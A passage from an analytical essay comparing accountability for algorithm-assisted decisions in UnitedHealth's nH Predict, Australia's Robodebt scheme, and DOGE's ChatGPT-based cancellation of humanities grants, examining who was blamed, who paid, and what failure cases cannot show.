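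The government also argued that any bias in the selection came from ChatGPT. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She thought it didn't matter whether ChatGPT had classified a particular grant correctly, because DOGE had used the label as a reason to cancel the grant.

In May 2026, McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but didn't require it to pay the grants immediately. The order imposes no personal penalty on McDonald, Fox or Cavanaugh. The White House called the ruling "egregiously wrong" and expects to win as the litigation continues, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *DOGE’s cuts to Jewish humanities grants were unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). ACLS, one of the groups that sued, notes in *Federal judge rules to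 restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* that McDonald has since been nominated as permanent chair.

### Who answered, and who paid

| | nH Predict | Robodebt | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had formal authority | NaviHealth's physicians | Cabinet, on Morrison's proposal | The acting chair |
| What the software supplied | A predicted length of stay | A debt based on average income | A yes-or-no label and a brief reason |
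| What the approver saw | A file that a case manager had prepared | A misleading proposal from officials | A list the chair couldn't change |
| Who has had to explain | The company | Ministers and senior officials | The acting chair and two DOGE staff |
| Who has borne consequences | Insurers that lost appeals; a case manager who missed targets | Several officials, and taxpayers | The government, which must withdraw the letters |

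Morrison and McDonald both had to explain themselves under oath. Their formal positions helped investigators find them, but their explanations were useful mainly because investigators could check them against documents. Without the emails, McDonald's claim to have made the final decision would have been much harder to reject. UnitedHealth has answered for its physicians in statements and court filings, which is very different from a physician explaining why a particular patient was ready to go home.

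In these cases, blame mostly didn't fall on whoever was closest to the decision, contrary to what the moral crumple zone would lead us to expect. The Robodebt inquiries concentrated on senior officials and ministers, and McMahon focused on the people who had chosen the grants rather than the man whose name was on the letters. Elish studied how the public assigns blame, often soon after an accident, whereas these inquiries had years and could demand internal records. The difference may come more from the kind of investigation than from the kind of system.

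Lynch's dismissal comes closest of these examples to blame moving down to staff, but she says she lost her job partly because her patients stayed too long. NaviHealth had therefore made its staff accountable for departing from the prediction, with a clear measure and dismissal as a penalty. As far as we know, it had no equally strict target for wrongful denials. A rule like Britain's Senior Managers regime could at least have required a named executive to justify that choice.

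Those who chose a system also rarely paid for the harm. Australian taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements, and the judge in Walter's case could order payment for her care without finding out who had decided to rely on nH Predict. Compensation helps the person who receives it, but it may give the people who made the decision little reason to act differently next time.

Redress often did not depend on approval records. Millam won because she still needed care, and Robodebt's victims got their money back because averaging was unlawful, regardless of who had approved it. The grants ruling relied partly on evidence about who had made the decisions. But McMahon also found that the terminations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, which would probably have been enough to undo them even if McDonald had personally chosen every grant to terminate.

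The approval record may matter most in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. If the company promised that clinicians would decide, a record of what the physicians read, how long they took and how often they departed from the prediction could help either side.

### What three failures leave out

These three cases can't show how often approved decisions go wrong, because they attracted attention by going badly wrong. A minister who notices a legal problem and sends a proposal back doesn't cause a scandal, and neither does a physician who reads the whole file and keeps paying for a patient's care. The cases therefore can't show whether such refusals are common or rare.

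We also can't tell from these cases whether weak approval caused the failures. Suppose approvers accept at least 95% of recommendations in nine out of ten failed schemes. If they do the same in nine out of ten successful schemes, the acceptance rate wouldn't help us predict which schemes will fail. We would need a comparison group, and nobody has assembled one for these cases.

Appeal records have a similar gap. Ross and Herman report that most denials of skilled nursing care in federal records are eventually overturned, but, as with Cigna's appeals, that doesn't show how many unappealed denials were wrong. Some patients may have been too ill to appeal.

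The invented lender also differs from all three in who bears the loss. UnitedHealth, the Australian government and DOGE each saved money when a claim, benefit or grant ended, and whoever lost it bore most of the harm. A lender loses its own money when it approves a bad loan, so it has a stronger reason to find out why it did. This doesn't apply when it wrongly refuses a loan.
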